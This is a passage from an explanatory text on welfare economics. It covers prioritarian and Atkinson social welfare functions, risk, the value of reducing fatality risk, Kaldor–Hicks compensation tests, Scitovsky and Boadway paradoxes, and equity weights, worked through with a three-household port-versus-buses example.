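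Rank-weighted rules are closer to what a moderate egalitarian wants. They list people from worst off to best off, multiply each person's well-being by a weight that shrinks further down the list, and add up the results. These rules satisfy Pigou–Dalton and always count a gain to one person alone as an improvement. But they violate separability, the requirement that people unaffected by a choice should have no influence on it.

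For example, suppose three people have weights of 3, 2 and 1, with the highest for the worst off. A policy would raise Ben from 10 to 14, lower Ana from 30 to 23 and leave Carl unchanged. If Carl is at 0, Ben's gain has a weight of 2 and Ana's loss a weight of 1, so the policy is an improvement (8 − 7 = +1). If Carl is at 100, their weights are 3 and 2, so the same policy makes things worse (12 − 14 = −2).

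An egalitarian may see nothing wrong with this, since Carl's level affects how unequal the three of them are. In practice, though, an advisor would have to find out how well off everyone in the country is before comparing two policies that affect a single town. The utilitarian sum, prioritarian functions and leximin are all separable, so an advisor using any of them can ignore people the policies don't affect.

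### The three households and the zero point

To apply an Atkinson function to the three-household example, an advisor must first decide what counts as zero well-being. Suppose a household on £1,500 a year has zero well-being, so that w = ln(income/£1,500). The three households then start with well-being of 2.30, 3.00 and 4.09. With γ = 1, g is ln w, and the projects change each household's transformed well-being as follows.

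| Household | Port | Bus network |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest (£15,000) | −0.015 | +0.022 |
| Middle (£30,000) | 0 | +0.003 |
| Richest (£90,000) | +0.011 | −0.002 |
| **Sum (before rounding the entries)** | **−0.004** | **+0.024** |

The buses still rank first, but the port now ranks below doing nothing, though it ranked above under utilitarianism with the same utility curve. A small change in well-being is weighted by 1/w, so a unit of well-being counts about 1.8 times as much for the poorest household as for the richest, which turns the port's small net gain into a net loss. Leximin gives the same order, because the poorest household does best with the buses and worst with the port.

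The utilitarian sum at η = 1.3 did the same, without giving anyone priority. When policies affect only income, nobody could tell from these recommendations whether an advisor was using a high estimate of η or a prioritarian function. The difference would show up in a choice between two people with the same income, one healthy and one ill.

The figure of 1.8 depends on where the zero of the well-being scale is set. Moving the zero adds the same amount to everyone's well-being in every outcome. A utilitarian can ignore this, because it changes all the sums equally. But the weights in an Atkinson function depend on the ratio of one person's well-being to another's, and adding a constant changes the ratio.

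| Income at which well-being is zero | Weight on poorest relative to richest | Port | Bus network |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 1.2 | +0.0003 | +0.006 |
| £1,500 | 1.8 | −0.004 | +0.024 |
| £10,000 | 5.4 | −0.068 | +0.127 |

The port ranks above doing nothing only if the zero is below about £23 a year. Nobody would set it that low deliberately, but an analyst could easily do so by accident. The formula w = ln(income) puts the zero at £1 if income is measured in pounds, but at £1,000 if it is measured in thousands of pounds, which reverses the ranking.

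Critics object that a moral conclusion should not depend on which life counts as having zero well-being. A utilitarian can compare one household's gain with another's loss without answering that question, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle it. The logarithmic formula also fails for anyone whose well-being is below zero, since a negative number has no logarithm.

Adler responds by setting the zero at a life on $1,000 a year, roughly the World Bank's threshold for extreme poverty, and treating a year at that income as neither better nor worse for a person than not being alive. This is less arbitrary than letting the choice of units set it, but it implies, uncomfortably, that an extra year of life on $900 would count as a harm.

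Another option is a function such as g(w) = −e^(−βw), with β > 0, where two people's relative weights depend only on the difference between their well-being levels, so the choice of zero point does not matter. The drawback is that a one-unit gap gives the worse-off person as much extra priority when both people are comfortable as when both are destitute.

### Priority under risk

Most policies change people's chances of doing well rather than guaranteeing them a fixed level of well-being, and this creates a dilemma for prioritarians. Adler illustrates it with two people, Lillian and Maya. Under one policy, one of them will have a well-being of 70 and the other 30, with an even chance of it being either way round. The other policy gives each of them slightly less than 50 for certain, which we can take to be 48.

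The gamble gives each of them an expected well-being of 50, which is better than 48. Ex ante Pareto, the third premise of Harsanyi's theorem, therefore requires choosing the gamble. But a prioritarian with γ = 1 ranks (48, 48) above both (70, 30) and (30, 70), and would do so for any ε below about 4.2. The gamble is then certain to turn out worse, so choosing it violates dominance, the principle that one policy is better than another if each of its possible outcomes is better than every possible outcome of the other.

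Utilitarians have no such problem, because they rank both results of the gamble above (48, 48). For prioritarians there is no way to satisfy both principles, and Adler notes that the same is true of any SWF that satisfies Pigou–Dalton. They have to choose which one to give up. Writing E for the expected value, the two simplest ways of combining g with probabilities are:

- Ex post prioritarianism: rank policies by E[g(w₁)] + … + E[g(w_N)].
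- Ex ante prioritarianism: rank policies by g(E[w₁]) + … + g(E[w_N]).

An ex post prioritarian transforms people's well-being in each possible outcome and then averages over the outcomes. An ex ante prioritarian averages first and then transforms. At γ = 1 the scores are:

| Rule | Gamble | 48 each for certain | Principle given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | 7.65 | 7.74 | ex ante Pareto |
| Ex ante | 7.82 | 7.74 | dominance |

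Adler prefers the ex post rule. He asks us to imagine an adviser who shares our values and knows how the gamble would turn out. Whatever the result, this adviser would tell a prioritarian to choose (48, 48), and it seems irrational to ignore advice we already know we would get. He also thinks ex ante Pareto is less compelling than it looks. One of the two people is certain to end up with 30 and would have been better off with 48. The gamble looks good for both only because nobody knows who that will be. Adler admits this is probably a minority view among people who work on SWFs.

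Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a difficult objection to prioritarianism in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Others* (2009). They imagine a person who will soon develop either a very severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability. One treatment helps only with the severe impairment and the other only with the slight one, and she must choose between them before she knows which impairment she will have. Suppose the first treatment would raise her well-being from 20 to 30 if the impairment is severe, and the second from 80 to 90 if it is slight. Her expected well-being is 55 with either treatment, so she can reasonably be indifferent, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that a stranger choosing for her should be indifferent too. But if one person will be severely impaired and another slightly, the stranger should help the first.

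An ex post prioritarian cannot treat these cases differently, and would insist on the treatment for the severe impairment even when there is only one patient. This would hold even if that treatment raised her only to 28, although the other treatment would then give her better prospects and the choice affects nobody else.

The ex post rule seems wrong for a doctor deciding on behalf of one patient. Adler's defence of the rule doesn't help here. No second person ends up worse off, and a fully informed adviser would recommend whichever treatment matched the impairment, so dominance doesn't settle the choice.

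It is easier to defend for governments, which deal with large numbers of people. If a million people face this risk independently, about half a million will be severely impaired. Choosing the treatment for the slight impairment would leave those people at 20 so that others could rise from 80 to 90. This is much closer to the case with two people, although each patient could still say beforehand that the two treatments suited them equally well.

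A third rule replaces each outcome with an equally good one where everyone has the same well-being, then averages those levels. At γ = 1, the level for (70, 30) is about 45.8. For a single person, this is the same as maximising expected well-being, so it gives the answer that Otsuka and Voorhoeve want. The rule also satisfies dominance, but it is not separable, and Adler rejects it mainly because that makes it much harder to apply.

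### Whose lives to protect

Regulations on pollution, road safety and toxic chemicals slightly reduce the risk of death for many people, usually at some cost in income. Adler's 2025 book compares how different rules value such reductions, using a newer version of the simulation mentioned in the first section. The simulation divides a population into 25 equal groups, one for each combination of five ages from 20 to 60 and five income levels. Incomes and death rates are based on US data, so incomes rise until about age 50 and then fall, and poorer people tend to die earlier. Each year of life adds ln(income/$1,000) to a person's lifetime well-being.

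The social value of risk reduction is the rate at which an SWF's total rises as a person's risk of dying this year falls. Let W₀ be the lifetime well-being of a person who dies now, and W₁ their lifetime well-being if they survive the year, which is still uncertain. The value is then

- E[W₁] − W₀ for the utilitarian sum, and
- E[g(W₁)] − g(W₀) for ex post prioritarianism.

Unweighted cost–benefit analysis uses the rate at which the person would give up income for safety. This equals the utilitarian value divided by the expected value of an extra dollar to that person. The table gives the value of the same small reduction in risk for six of the groups, with the poorest 60-year-olds set at 1.

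| Age and income group | Unweighted cost–benefit analysis | Utilitarian sum | Prioritarian, γ = 1 | Prioritarian, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, poorest fifth | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| 20, richest fifth | 10.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 40, poorest fifth | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 40, richest fifth | 25.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 60, poorest fifth | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60, richest fifth | 12.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

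As in the older simulation, cost–benefit analysis favours the rich far more strongly than the utilitarian sum does. At the same age, it favours them by a factor of more than ten, compared with about two for the utilitarian sum. Adler thinks protection from lethal risks should not depend on what people can afford (Duke Law, 2026).

Adler calls even the utilitarian preference for the rich unwelcome. This preference almost disappears at γ = 1. If every year of one life is twice as good as every year of another, the difference in quality cancels out, because ln(2W₁) − ln(2W₀) equals ln W₁ − ln W₀. At γ = 2 the function favours the poor. A more general study, *Prioritarianism and Fatality Risk Regulation* (2022), likewise finds that the value of reducing a person's risk can fall with income if the priority given to the worse off is strong enough.

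The rules also differ on age. Cost–benefit analysis gives slightly less weight to the poorest 20-year-olds than to the poorest 60-year-olds. The 20-year-olds would pay less for safety because they earn about $8,000 a year, compared with $25,000 for the 60-year-olds. A utilitarian favours the young because they have far more years to lose. A prioritarian has the further reason that someone who dies at 20 has had much less well-being than someone who dies at 60.

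This second reason corresponds to what philosophers call the "fair innings" view. Adler quotes an example from Greg Bognar in which a single dose of a drug would give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. If the years are equally good, a utilitarian is indifferent. If every year of both lives adds one unit of lifetime well-being, a prioritarian with γ = 1 values the younger patient's ten years about three times as highly, since the ratio of ln(30/20) to ln(80/70) is about three. At γ = 2 the ratio is more than nine.

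These ratios depend on measuring how well off people are over their whole lives, as Adler, Nagel and Rawls do. Parfit mentions the alternative of measuring how badly off people are at the time. He imagines a choice between slightly relieving some rich people's painful illness and paying for seaside holidays for the poor, where the holidays would be the larger benefit. On the whole-life measure, the holidays come first. Anyone who finds that hard to accept, or who thinks a twelvefold preference for poor 20-year-olds over poor 60-year-olds goes too far, can choose a lower γ or give some weight to people's present condition.

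Adler then uses these values to evaluate policies that reduce the risk of death by an average of 1 in 100,000 across the population, either equally for everyone or by 5 in 100,000 for one fifth of people. All 25 groups pay the same amount per person. The next table shows the highest cost per person at which each policy is still worth having.

| Who becomes safer | Unweighted cost–benefit analysis | Utilitarian sum | Prioritarian, γ = 1 | Prioritarian, γ = 2 |
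|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $96 | $50 | $65 | $94 |
| Youngest fifth | $55 | $72 | $118 | $223 |
| Oldest fifth | $64 | $27 | $24 | $20 |
| Poorest fifth | $23 | $36 | $63 | $118 |
| Richest fifth | $270 | $68 | $66 | $67 |

Under unweighted cost–benefit analysis, a government could charge everyone, including the poorest, $269 to make the richest fifth safer, but would have to reject a charge of $24 each to make the poorest fifth safer by the same amount. A prioritarian with γ = 2 would pay almost twice as much to protect the poorest as to protect the richest.

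Prioritarians also accept higher costs than utilitarians when everyone gains equally. A safety rule benefits people who would otherwise die this year, and so have less lifetime well-being than if they survived, while survivors bear the cost. As in the older simulation, the utilitarian and prioritarian limits rise if people pay in proportion to their incomes, but the cost–benefit limits don't change.

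US agencies avoid the most striking of these results by valuing everyone's safety at the same population average, typically around $10 million per statistical life (the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death). When Adler applies an average of this kind to his simulation, the highest acceptable cost is $96 for every policy. A reduction in risk then counts the same for rich and poor people, but it also counts the same at 20 as at 60, and it still makes no difference whether rich or poor people pay for it.

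## Compensation tests: could the winners pay, and do they?

The utilitarian sum, prioritarian functions and leximin all depend on interpersonal comparisons of welfare, which Robbins had persuaded many economists to distrust. Banzhaf (2023) notes in *Distribution and Disputation* that Robbins also ruled out introspection as evidence, because it reveals only one's own mind. Robbins treated these comparisons as value judgements, which he thought had no place in pure science.

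This left economists with very little to recommend. In 1938 Roy Harrod gave the example of the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's duties on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper and land less valuable. If nobody could compare the landlords' loss with everyone else's gain, he wrote, the economist as adviser was "completely stultified".

Recognising a Pareto improvement requires no such comparison, because nobody loses, but almost no policy is one. *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (Hicks, 1939) explains that any ordinary change in economic policy alters prices, which helps people on one side of the market and hurts those on the other. *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics* (Glick and Lozada, 2021) points out that US courts hear only real disputes, which have a loser, so a judge can never use the Pareto rule to decide a case.

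### Kaldor's way out

In *Welfare Propositions of Economics and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1939), Nicholas Kaldor argued that economists could recommend repealing the Corn Laws without comparing anyone's satisfactions. He reasoned that repeal would lower the price of corn and the landlords' incomes. Since total money income would stay the same, other people's incomes would rise by as much as the landlords' fell. The government could tax away those increases and give the money to the landlords, leaving everyone with their old income and cheaper bread. Kaldor considered whether the landlords should actually get the money "a political question", on which an economist had no special authority.

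Hicks adopted Kaldor's method, which seemed to avoid the need to weight different people's satisfactions. He compared an economist who adds up satisfactions to someone taking a temperature with many thermometers, all working on different principles. Combining the readings requires weights, and Hicks saw no reason to choose one set over another. He noted that equal weights were just one possibility among many.

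The Kaldor–Hicks test approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain. Its weakness is that it doesn't require them to pay. Kaldor showed that everyone would be better off if the Corn Laws were repealed and the landlords compensated. It doesn't follow that repeal without compensation is better than keeping the laws, because it leaves the landlords poorer. If the government compensates them, the Pareto rule already approves the change, so the Kaldor–Hicks test is unnecessary. Otherwise, someone still has to judge that the landlords' loss matters less than everyone else's gain.

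The issue is still debated. Glick and Lozada (2025) argue that the standard case for free trade depends on potential compensation, and they draw on later retractions by Hicks and by Paul Samuelson.

### From the test to a sum of money

An analyst can apply the test by adding up monetary equivalents. Let mᵢ be person i's monetary equivalent for a change, counted as negative if the change hurts them. If

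m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N > 0,

the winners would pay more than the losers would need, so there seems to be enough money to compensate everyone. Layard and Glaister, in *Introduction*, divide cost–benefit analysis into two steps: finding each person's gain or loss as that person would value it, and then working out what these changes imply for social welfare. Unweighted cost–benefit analysis reduces the second step to this sum.

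Arnold Harberger gave the method its best-known defence in 1971, in what he called an open letter to the profession. He asked economists to agree on three postulates:

1. The price that a buyer would pay for a unit in a competitive market measures its value to the buyer.
2. The price at which a supplier would sell a unit in a competitive market measures its value to the supplier.
3. When evaluating a project or policy, analysts should normally add up the costs and benefits to each member of the relevant group without regard to who receives them.

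Harberger wanted a common professional standard so that one economist could check another's work. He pointed out that national income statistics also add up money regardless of whose it is. He accepted that the distribution of income might be the most important thing about a project, but he grouped it with national defence and natural beauty as subjects on which economists have no special expertise. His later course, *Introduction to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Harberger, 2008), gives an example of what the method does well. Economists can use it to measure the waste when every household gets the same ration of milk, although some want it far more than others.

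This is a sensible division of labour, as long as someone else actually considers the distribution. A common standard also makes it harder for analysts to rig the result by choosing convenient weights. The comparison with national income is less persuasive. National income is a statistic that readers can interpret as they like, but an advisor that ranks policies by their totals has already decided to weight everyone's pounds equally, even though Hicks found equal weights for satisfactions arbitrary.

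The choice of unit can determine which part of a deal counts as efficient, as Ellerman (2014) shows in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor-Hicks efficiency-equity analysis*. Layard and Glaister remark that bushels of corn would do as well as money. Suppose Mary values her apple at 50 cents and John values it at a dollar, so he buys it for 75 cents. The table shows the value of each half of the deal in each unit.

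| Unit | Apple goes from Mary to John | 75 cents goes from John to Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Money | +$0.50 | $0 |
| Apples | 0 | +0.75 apples |

Measured in money, moving the apple creates wealth and the payment only redistributes it. Measured in apples, the payment creates the wealth, because the money is worth three-quarters of an apple to John and one and a half to Mary, and moving the apple only redistributes it. The whole deal is a Pareto improvement and counts as a gain in either unit. Only the separate judgements of its two halves depend on the unit, and to apply the Kaldor–Hicks test is to approve one half without the other. Ellerman's argument refutes the claim that the sum measures efficiency and leaves all questions of distribution aside, but it doesn't refute someone who openly adopts money as a convention, as Harberger did.

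In a notorious 1991 memo, Lawrence Summers, then the World Bank's chief economist, suggested encouraging dirty industries to move to poor countries, where illness costs less in lost earnings. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson say in *The Philosophical Foundations of Mainstream Normative Economics* that he was not seriously proposing this. They note that moving the pollution without compensation would simply harm the poor countries. Under the convention, economists would still call it a net benefit if the rich countries could pay compensation and remain better off.

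### The port, with and without payment

In the three-household example, each household's monetary equivalent is its change in income. The unweighted sum ranks the port first (+£3,500), the buses second (+£500) and doing nothing last. Payments between the households can turn either project into a Pareto improvement, as the table shows.

| Option | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
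| Port, no payment | −£500 | £0 | +£4,000 | +£3,500 |
| Port, richest pays poorest £600 | +£100 | £0 | +£3,400 | +£3,500 |
| Port, richest pays poorest £1,300 and middle £300 | +£800 | +£300 | +£2,400 | +£3,500 |
| Buses, no payment | +£800 | +£300 | −£600 | +£500 |
| Buses, poorest pays richest £450 and middle pays £150 | +£350 | +£150 | £0 | +£500 |

If the port is built and the richest household pays the poorest £600, two households are better off than now and none is worse off. But an advisor using only the Pareto rule can't rank this option against the buses without compensation, because the poorest and middle households do better with the buses and the richest does better with the port. A utilitarian with logarithmic utility would choose the buses unless the payment to the poorest household exceeded about £810.

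The third row, in which the port comes with payments of £1,600 in all, is the best argument for the port. It leaves the richest household better off than the buses would, and the other two just as well off. This is possible because the port brings in £3,000 more than the buses. Anyone who rejects the port because of the poorest household's loss should ask whether these payments are possible before settling for the buses. If the payments aren't made, however, the poorest household loses £500, and the fact that it could have been compensated does not reduce that loss.

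### When the test contradicts itself

When money is the only good, the test always gives consistent answers. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that it can give inconsistent answers when there are several goods. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses a simple example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. The example has two goods, here called food and fuel, and (2, 0) means two units of food and no fuel.

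| | Person A | Person B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| State 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |

Suppose A prefers (1, 1) to (2, 0), and B prefers (1, 1) to (0, 2).

- **From state 1 to state 2.** B gains and A loses. In state 2, B could give A one unit of fuel. A would then have (1, 1), which A prefers to the original (2, 0), and B would have (0, 1), the same as in state 1. The move passes.
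- **From state 2 to state 1.** A gains and B loses. In state 1, A could give B one unit of food. B would then have (1, 1), which B prefers to (0, 2), and A would have (1, 0), the same as in state 2. This move passes too.

In each case the winner only breaks even, but if the goods are divisible, the winner could hand over slightly less than a full unit and both people would gain. So an advisor using the test would recommend moving from state 1 to state 2, and then moving back. An SWF can't produce this result, because it ranks states by the well-being people actually have in them, with no imagined payments.

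Scitovsky proposed a double test, which approves a move only if the move passes the compensation test and the reverse move fails it. Samuelson objected that the result still depends too much on how the goods happen to be divided. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Allan Feldman's entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, describes a case where the double test cannot choose between two states, but approves one of them once its goods are redistributed. Samuelson's own, much stricter criterion counts a new state as better only if, for every way of dividing what the old state offers, some way of dividing what the new one offers would make everyone better off. This avoids the contradiction, but few real policies could pass.

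### The Boadway paradox

Analysts usually calculate each winner's gain as a compensating variation, the most money that person could give up after the change and still be as well off as before. A loser's compensating variation is negative, and its size is the amount they would need to be as well off as before. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the sum of these amounts can be positive even if the change only moves goods from one person to another.

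Suppose Ann and Bob share 16 units of food and 16 of fuel. Ann always spends three-quarters of her budget on food, and Bob spends a quarter of his (her utility is food^¾ × fuel^¼, and his is food^¼ × fuel^¾). In the first state, Ann is rich and her demand makes food expensive. In the second, Bob is rich and food is cheap. Both states are efficient, so no trade could make one of them better off without hurting the other.

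| | Ann (food, fuel) | Bob (food, fuel) | Price of food, in fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann rich | (15, 10) | (1, 6) | 2 |
| Bob rich | (6, 1) | (10, 15) | ½ |

Now calculate the compensating variations, in units of fuel, at the prices that hold after each move.

| Move | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Ann rich to Bob rich | −10.1 | +14.3 | +4.2 |
| From Bob rich to Ann rich | +28.7 | −20.3 | +8.4 |

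Each move appears to create wealth, although the total amounts of food and fuel never change. At the prices that hold after a move, the two people's old bundles together cost the same as their new ones, because each pair of bundles contains all the goods in the economy. But each person could match their old well-being for less than the cost of their old bundle, by buying more of whatever has become cheaper. So compensating everyone appears to cost less than the goods are worth, and the sum is positive in both directions.

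Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, conclude that a positive sum doesn't prove that the winners could compensate the losers. They show that ruling out reversals would require households to have almost identical preferences of a special kind, so that rich and poor people divide an extra pound between goods in the same way, which real households don't do. Blackorby and Donaldson also reject the ethical judgements built into the sum, and this objection would remain even if the arithmetic were perfect.

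Jones replies to Boadway in *The "Boadway Paradox" revisited* that the paradox arises only because analysts use prices at which markets would not clear once people received compensation. In the example, Ann would spend most of her compensation on food and drive its price back up, and Bob's apparent surplus of 4.2 would disappear. Jones is right, but the analyst would then have to model how prices throughout the economy would respond, which is much harder than looking up market prices.

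The error hardly matters for small projects. If a transfer between Ann and Bob raises the price of food from 1 to 1.1, the false surplus is only about 2 per cent of the winner's gain, compared with 29 per cent in the first move above. An advisor can probably ignore the error when assessing one bus network, but probably not when assessing a national tariff or a carbon tax.

Just and colleagues make a similar case about Scitovsky reversals. If the economy's productive capacity doesn't change, reversals require an inferior good, one that people buy less of as they get richer. If capacity changes, reversals require that the economy can now produce more of one good but less of another, whereas ordinary technical progress lets it produce more of everything. They add that reversals disappear if the winners actually pay, or if one of the states compared is already efficient.

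Richard Zerbe, one of the three, is less reassuring in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, where he and Tyler Scott accept that changes in the law can easily produce this kind of trade-off. A stricter pollution rule, for example, may mean cleaner air but fewer factory goods. Governments make rules as well as build things, so reversals could affect some of their most important decisions. Reversals are still a smaller worry than the £500 that the poorest household loses even when the test is consistent.

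### Does everyone win in the long run?

Zerbe and Scott would drop the compensation test and defend cost–benefit analysis on the grounds that a person who loses from one project may gain from the next. If a government always adopts projects whose benefits exceed their costs, nearly everyone may come out ahead over time, even without compensation.

Suppose the government carries out 20 projects like the port, and chance decides each time which of the three households loses £500 a year, which is unaffected and which gains £4,000. Each household would then gain an average of £1,167 a year per project, with about a 0.2 per cent chance of being worse off after all 20. Projects like the buses would bring each household an average of only £167. All three households, including the one that is now the poorest, would therefore have good reason to accept the unweighted sum in advance.

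A long series of projects evens out random gains and losses, but a household that loses every time gets steadily poorer. If the poorest household lost from every port, after 20 ports it would have lost £10,000 of its £15,000 a year.

Zerbe and Scott tested the idea in simulations of up to 100 projects. A random group of people shared the benefits of each project, and everyone paid towards it in line with the distribution of US income tax. After about 20 projects, roughly 90 per cent of people had gained more than they had paid. Adding more projects didn't raise this figure, because the top 10 per cent of taxpayers paid about 70 per cent of the costs but were no more likely than others to benefit. When everyone paid the same amount, nobody ended up worse off in most simulations. Even when bad forecasting meant that 40 per cent of projects cost more than they were worth, an average of 78 per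 cent of people gained more than they paid.

These results were less robust when winning once made a person more likely to win again. At least nine in ten people ended up better off in 91 per cent of simulations where each win or loss changed a person's weight in the next draw by less than 10 per cent, but in only 60 per cent of all simulations where the change was less than 30 per cent. Zerbe and Scott say that with stronger effects, nobody can assume the projects will make everyone better off.

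There are reasons to expect such effects in practice. Zerbe and Scott acknowledge that projects that benefit the rich may be more likely to pass the test, because the rich can pay more for what they want. They also warn of a downward spiral, in which poorer people bear the cost of one project, can afford to pay less for the next, and so count for less when the government decides on it. In their simulation, people lose only by paying tax, whereas in some of the historical cases people lost their homes or livelihoods, and few would expect later projects to make up for that.

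The argument therefore supports unweighted cost–benefit analysis only for a government that can show that different people lose from one project to the next. Zerbe and Scott suggest looking back over past projects and choosing later ones that benefit earlier losers. That would require a running record of each group's gains and losses, which a single project's total can't provide.

### Requiring the winners to pay

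A government could instead require that the losers actually receive enough compensation to be no worse off than before. This would close the gap in Kaldor's argument and answer the poorest household's complaint that it was made worse off for someone else's gain.

Hicks came close to this view. He complained that economic progress had accumulated "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He wanted economists to consider every reform together with some measure of compensation, and to withhold approval until they had judged the effects of both. But he didn't think governments should always pay. Some losers might not deserve much consideration, and others, such as a firm overtaken by a new invention, had taken a risk they should have foreseen. He added that if governments always used this second excuse, the case for pursuing efficiency would be much weaker.

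The first practical difficulty is finding the losers. Years after it opens, a port may raise rents in one district and take trade from a shop in another. Zerbe and Scott think that the cost of identifying losers, measuring their losses and paying them would usually cancel the project's net gain. This is an argument against case-by-case payment for small, scattered losses, but it is weaker when a project imposes large losses on a few people whom the government can easily identify, such as those whose land it takes.

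People also have a reason to exaggerate their losses. The buses cost the richest household £600 and bring the other two £1,100. If the richest household claims a loss of £900 and the others pay it, it profits by £300. If it claims £1,200 and the government believes it, the government will wrongly conclude that the winners can't afford to pay and cancel a worthwhile project. A fixed formula based on market prices is harder to manipulate, but it underpays anyone whose loss is greater than average.

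Raising the money for compensation also has a cost, because almost any tax or payment changes how people work and produce. Hicks recognised this and expected that counting the cost would rule out many reforms with small gains. Suppose that delivering £1 of compensation costs the winners £2. The richest household can still compensate the port's loser, since it would pay £1,000 and remain £3,000 ahead. But compensating the richest household for the £600 it loses from the buses would cost the other two households £1,200, which is £100 more than they gain. A strict rule would then allow the port and forbid the buses.

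Another problem is that a later government may stop paying the promised compensation, while the poorest household would still lose £500 every year that the port operates. The household can't respond by closing the port. A lump sum paid before construction starts is much safer. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, about £16,700 would provide £500 a year indefinitely.

Money may also be a poor substitute for what people lose. Kaldor noted in a footnote that workers who enjoy their trade and have to leave it will need more than their old income to be as well off as before, and that people who feel a policy interferes with their freedom may too. In principle the test covers such losses, because it counts whatever sum the losers would accept, but an analyst who counts only lost earnings will miss them. Some people would accept no sum for their home or their life. Governments can pay people in advance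 for small increases in the risk of death, but that doesn't compensate the person who dies.

Even if paying were easy, a strict requirement to compensate losers would give each of them a veto over change. To get their buses, the two poorer households would have to pay £600 to a household with £90,000 a year. The rule protects whatever people have now, however they came to have it. If the government had already built the port without paying anyone, it would have to compensate the richest household for the loss of its £4,000 before closing the port. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

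A government could avoid this by compensating only losers who are poor or whose losses are severe. It would then pay the poorest household for its losses from the port, and build the buses without paying the richest. But to decide who qualifies, it would have to judge which losers are worse off, and so make the interpersonal comparisons that Kaldor and Hicks hoped to do without.

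## Equity weights in cost–benefit analysis

An analyst willing to compare people's well-being can keep most of the methods of cost–benefit analysis. The analyst calculates the same monetary equivalents but multiplies each by an equity weight before adding them up. Poorer groups have higher weights, so the poorest household's £500 loss from the port counts for more than £500, and the richest household's £4,000 gain counts for less than £4,000.

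### Deriving the weight

The weight comes from the utility curve in the first section, whose slope at income y is y^(−η). If a policy changes a household's income by a small amount Δ, the household's utility changes by about y^(−η) × Δ. Adding these changes across households gives the approximate change in the utilitarian sum.

That total is in units of utility, which mean little to a finance minister. Analysts therefore divide it by the value of an extra pound at some reference income r, which is r^(−η). Each household's gain or loss then has the weight

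(r / y)^η,

and the total is in pounds as they are worth to somebody on the reference income. Dividing every option's score by the same number can't change the ranking, so the choice of r matters only when an analyst compares the total with figures that have no weights.

The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which British departments must follow when proposing significant public spending, uses the national median income as the reference and sets η at 1.3. Suppose the middle household's £30,000 is the national median and the three households are the same size.

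| Household | Weight | Port | Bus network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest (£15,000) | 2.46 | −£1,231 | +£1,970 |
| Middle (£30,000) | 1 | £0 | +£300 |
| Richest (£90,000) | 0.24 | +£959 | −£144 |
| **Weighted total** | | **−£272** | **+£2,126** |
| **Unweighted total** | | **+£3,500** | **+£500** |

With equity weights, the port falls from first place to last. It scores about −£270, below doing nothing, while the buses score about +£2,130. A pound counts roughly ten times as much for the poorest household as for the richest, but the richest household gains only eight times what the poorest loses from the port.

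### Small changes and large ones

The weight values every pound at the household's starting income, but a pound is worth less to a household as it gets richer and more as it gets poorer. Weighting therefore overstates gains and understates losses. The error, as a share of the gain or loss, is about η/2 times the proportional change in income. For the port, weighting overstates the richest household's gain by about 3 per cent and understates the poorest household's loss by about 2 per cent. The full utilitarian calculation, converted into the same pounds, gives −£330 for the port and +£2,060 for the buses, so the approximation is adequate here.

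Equity weights can give the wrong answer when a policy changes people's incomes by a lot. Suppose a port ten times as large takes £5,000 a year from the poorest household and gives £40,000 to the richest. With η = 1, the weights are 2 and ⅓, and the weighted total is about +£3,300. But the utilitarian sum falls by the equivalent of about £1,100, because the poorest household has lost a third of its income and the last pounds it gave up were worth much more to it than the first. When changes are this big, an advisor that knows each household's income before and after the policy should calculate the utilities directly.

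A prioritarian weight has a second factor. If the SWF adds up g(w), with g from the Atkinson family, an extra pound adds to the total in proportion to its effect on well-being and to the importance of that well-being. The weight becomes

(r / y)^η × (w(r) / w(y))^γ.

With η = 1, γ = 1 and the zero of well-being at £1,500 a year, the poorest household's weight is 2 × 1.30 = 2.60, and the richest household's is 0.33 × 0.73 = 0.24. These are almost the same as the British weights, but the Green Book justifies its weights entirely by the falling value of money as people get richer. A minister who also wants to give priority to the worse off would do better to add the second factor openly than to raise η, because a higher η looks like a finding about how people value money.

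### How large is η?

The weighted score of the port is zero when 500 × 2^η = 4,000 × 3^(−η), which simplifies to 6^η = 8 and gives η ≈ 1.16. In British appraisal this is called a switching value, the value of an assumption at which the conclusion reverses. The utilitarian sum gave about 1.14, and the difference comes from the approximation.

| η | Weight on poorest | Weight on richest | Port | Bus network |
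|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +£3,500 | +£500 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.33 | +£333 | +£1,700 |
| 1.2 | 2.30 | 0.27 | −£78 | +£1,977 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 0.21 | −£460 | +£2,282 |
| 1.6 | 3.03 | 0.17 | −£826 | +£2,622 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 0.11 | −£1,556 | +£3,433 |

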